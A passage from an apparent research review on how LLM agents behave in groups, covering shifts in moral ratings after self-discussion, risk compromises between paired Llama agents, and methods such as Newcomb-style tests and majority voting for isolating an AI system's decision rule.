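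Suppose two calls each return a random 0 or 1, and a script reports whether they match. The report is fully determined by the two outputs together but can't be predicted from either one alone, so the system has high synergy, yet it has no goals. In the guessing game, every prompt gave the agents the same goal of hitting the target. The advice to think about others plausibly changed what the agents expected from one another, so the different pattern of coordination is not evidence of a new decision rule.

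### Moral judgments after a discussion

Groups of people are more willing than individuals to accept harming one person to benefit many. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models show the same shift. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act in a moral dilemma was, on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

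All six models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable after a discussion, though for GPT-4.1 the increase was clear only in groups of three. Overall, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

In people, greater sensitivity to consequences seems to explain the shift. No single explanation fit all the models. On a standard questionnaire, five of the six became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. It is doubtful that the models also became more impartial between strangers and friends. Keshmirian and colleagues report an increase for all the models together, but their results for individual models show no significant increases and three significant decreases.

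The discursive dilemma cannot explain this shift, because the shift does not depend on how a script combines fixed opinions. The agents' private ratings after the discussion had also moved. The text of the discussion had changed their judgments, at least for the rest of that conversation. A useful control would be a single call that argues with itself for six rounds, since thinking longer might have a similar effect.

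The change is most naturally described as a change in values. CDT and EDT both take an agent's values as given, so a group can become more utilitarian while following either theory throughout.

Discussion also doesn't always push models towards an extreme. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested for group polarisation, in which people who discuss an issue together move further in the direction they already leaned. Across 24 configurations of simulated groups, the average shift was only −0.09 points on the rating scale.

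### Sharing a risk

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of Llama 3.3 agents that had to take risks together. In each trial, an agent chose one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered more food but more danger from a predator, which agents had to learn by experience. After 120 trials alone, each agent played 60 with a partner, and the pair went to the midpoint of their two choices. Role prompts made some agents averse to risk, some neutral and some bold.

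If the agents had kept choosing as they did alone, the midpoint rule would have fixed each pair's average location. The actual locations were mostly higher:

| Pair | Midpoint of what such agents chose alone | Average location of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Bold and neutral | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Bold and averse | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Averse and neutral | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The cautious partners changed their behavior more than the bold ones did, the reverse of what happens among people. They may have come to mind risk less, or they may have kept the same values and learned that the food was worth the danger. A cautious agent with a bold partner sees what happens at locations it had avoided, and the results there were good. Cautious agents earned 7.7 points per trial alone, while each agent in the mixed pairs earned 15.9.

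People in this task adjust to each other step by step, and move more when their partner has just moved towards them. Okada and colleagues found no detectable sign of this in the models. Pairs of people and pairs of agents thus reach similar compromises in different ways, so we can't tell from the compromise alone how a pair reached it.

How other models affect a model's behaviour also depends on the situation. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models competed with one another instead of sharing a result. Active models became more active when they faced different opponents, while the most cautious model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, became more cautious.

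### Isolating the decision rule

A single choice may not show whether an agent is weighing the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a possible disaster. Reaching the target is the best result only if the risk of disaster is above 50%. If a group contributes when the risk is 90%, its members might be responding to the danger, or they might contribute whatever the risk. To tell which, the experimenter has to lower the risk and see whether they still contribute.

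In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter can likewise vary the predictor's accuracy for both the system and its calls. If the system takes one box ten percentage points more often than a call does at every accuracy, it merely has a stronger tendency to take one box. If a call's choices stay the same as the accuracy varies but the system switches near the break-even accuracy, there is a serious possibility that the system follows a different decision rule.

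The experimenter would still need to check beliefs and values separately. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* draws on a question set in which one question describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and late waking, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. A system that answers yes has a mistaken causal belief, so it could recommend getting up early and still be following CDT. A plain gamble without a predictor would help to check values. An agent that values money by its square root prefers a sure 1,000 dollars to a 60% chance of 2,000, whereas one that values every dollar equally takes the gamble.

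Voting can turn a weak response to the predictor's accuracy into a strong one. If a call takes one box in 45% of samples when the predictor is 60% accurate, and in 55% when it is 90% accurate, a majority vote over 101 samples takes one box about 16% and 84% of the time. The vote alone makes the system appear to follow the evidence much more closely than its calls do. Before attributing a new decision rule to such a system, the experimenter should calculate what voting would produce from the calls' own frequencies and check whether the system's choices differ from that result.
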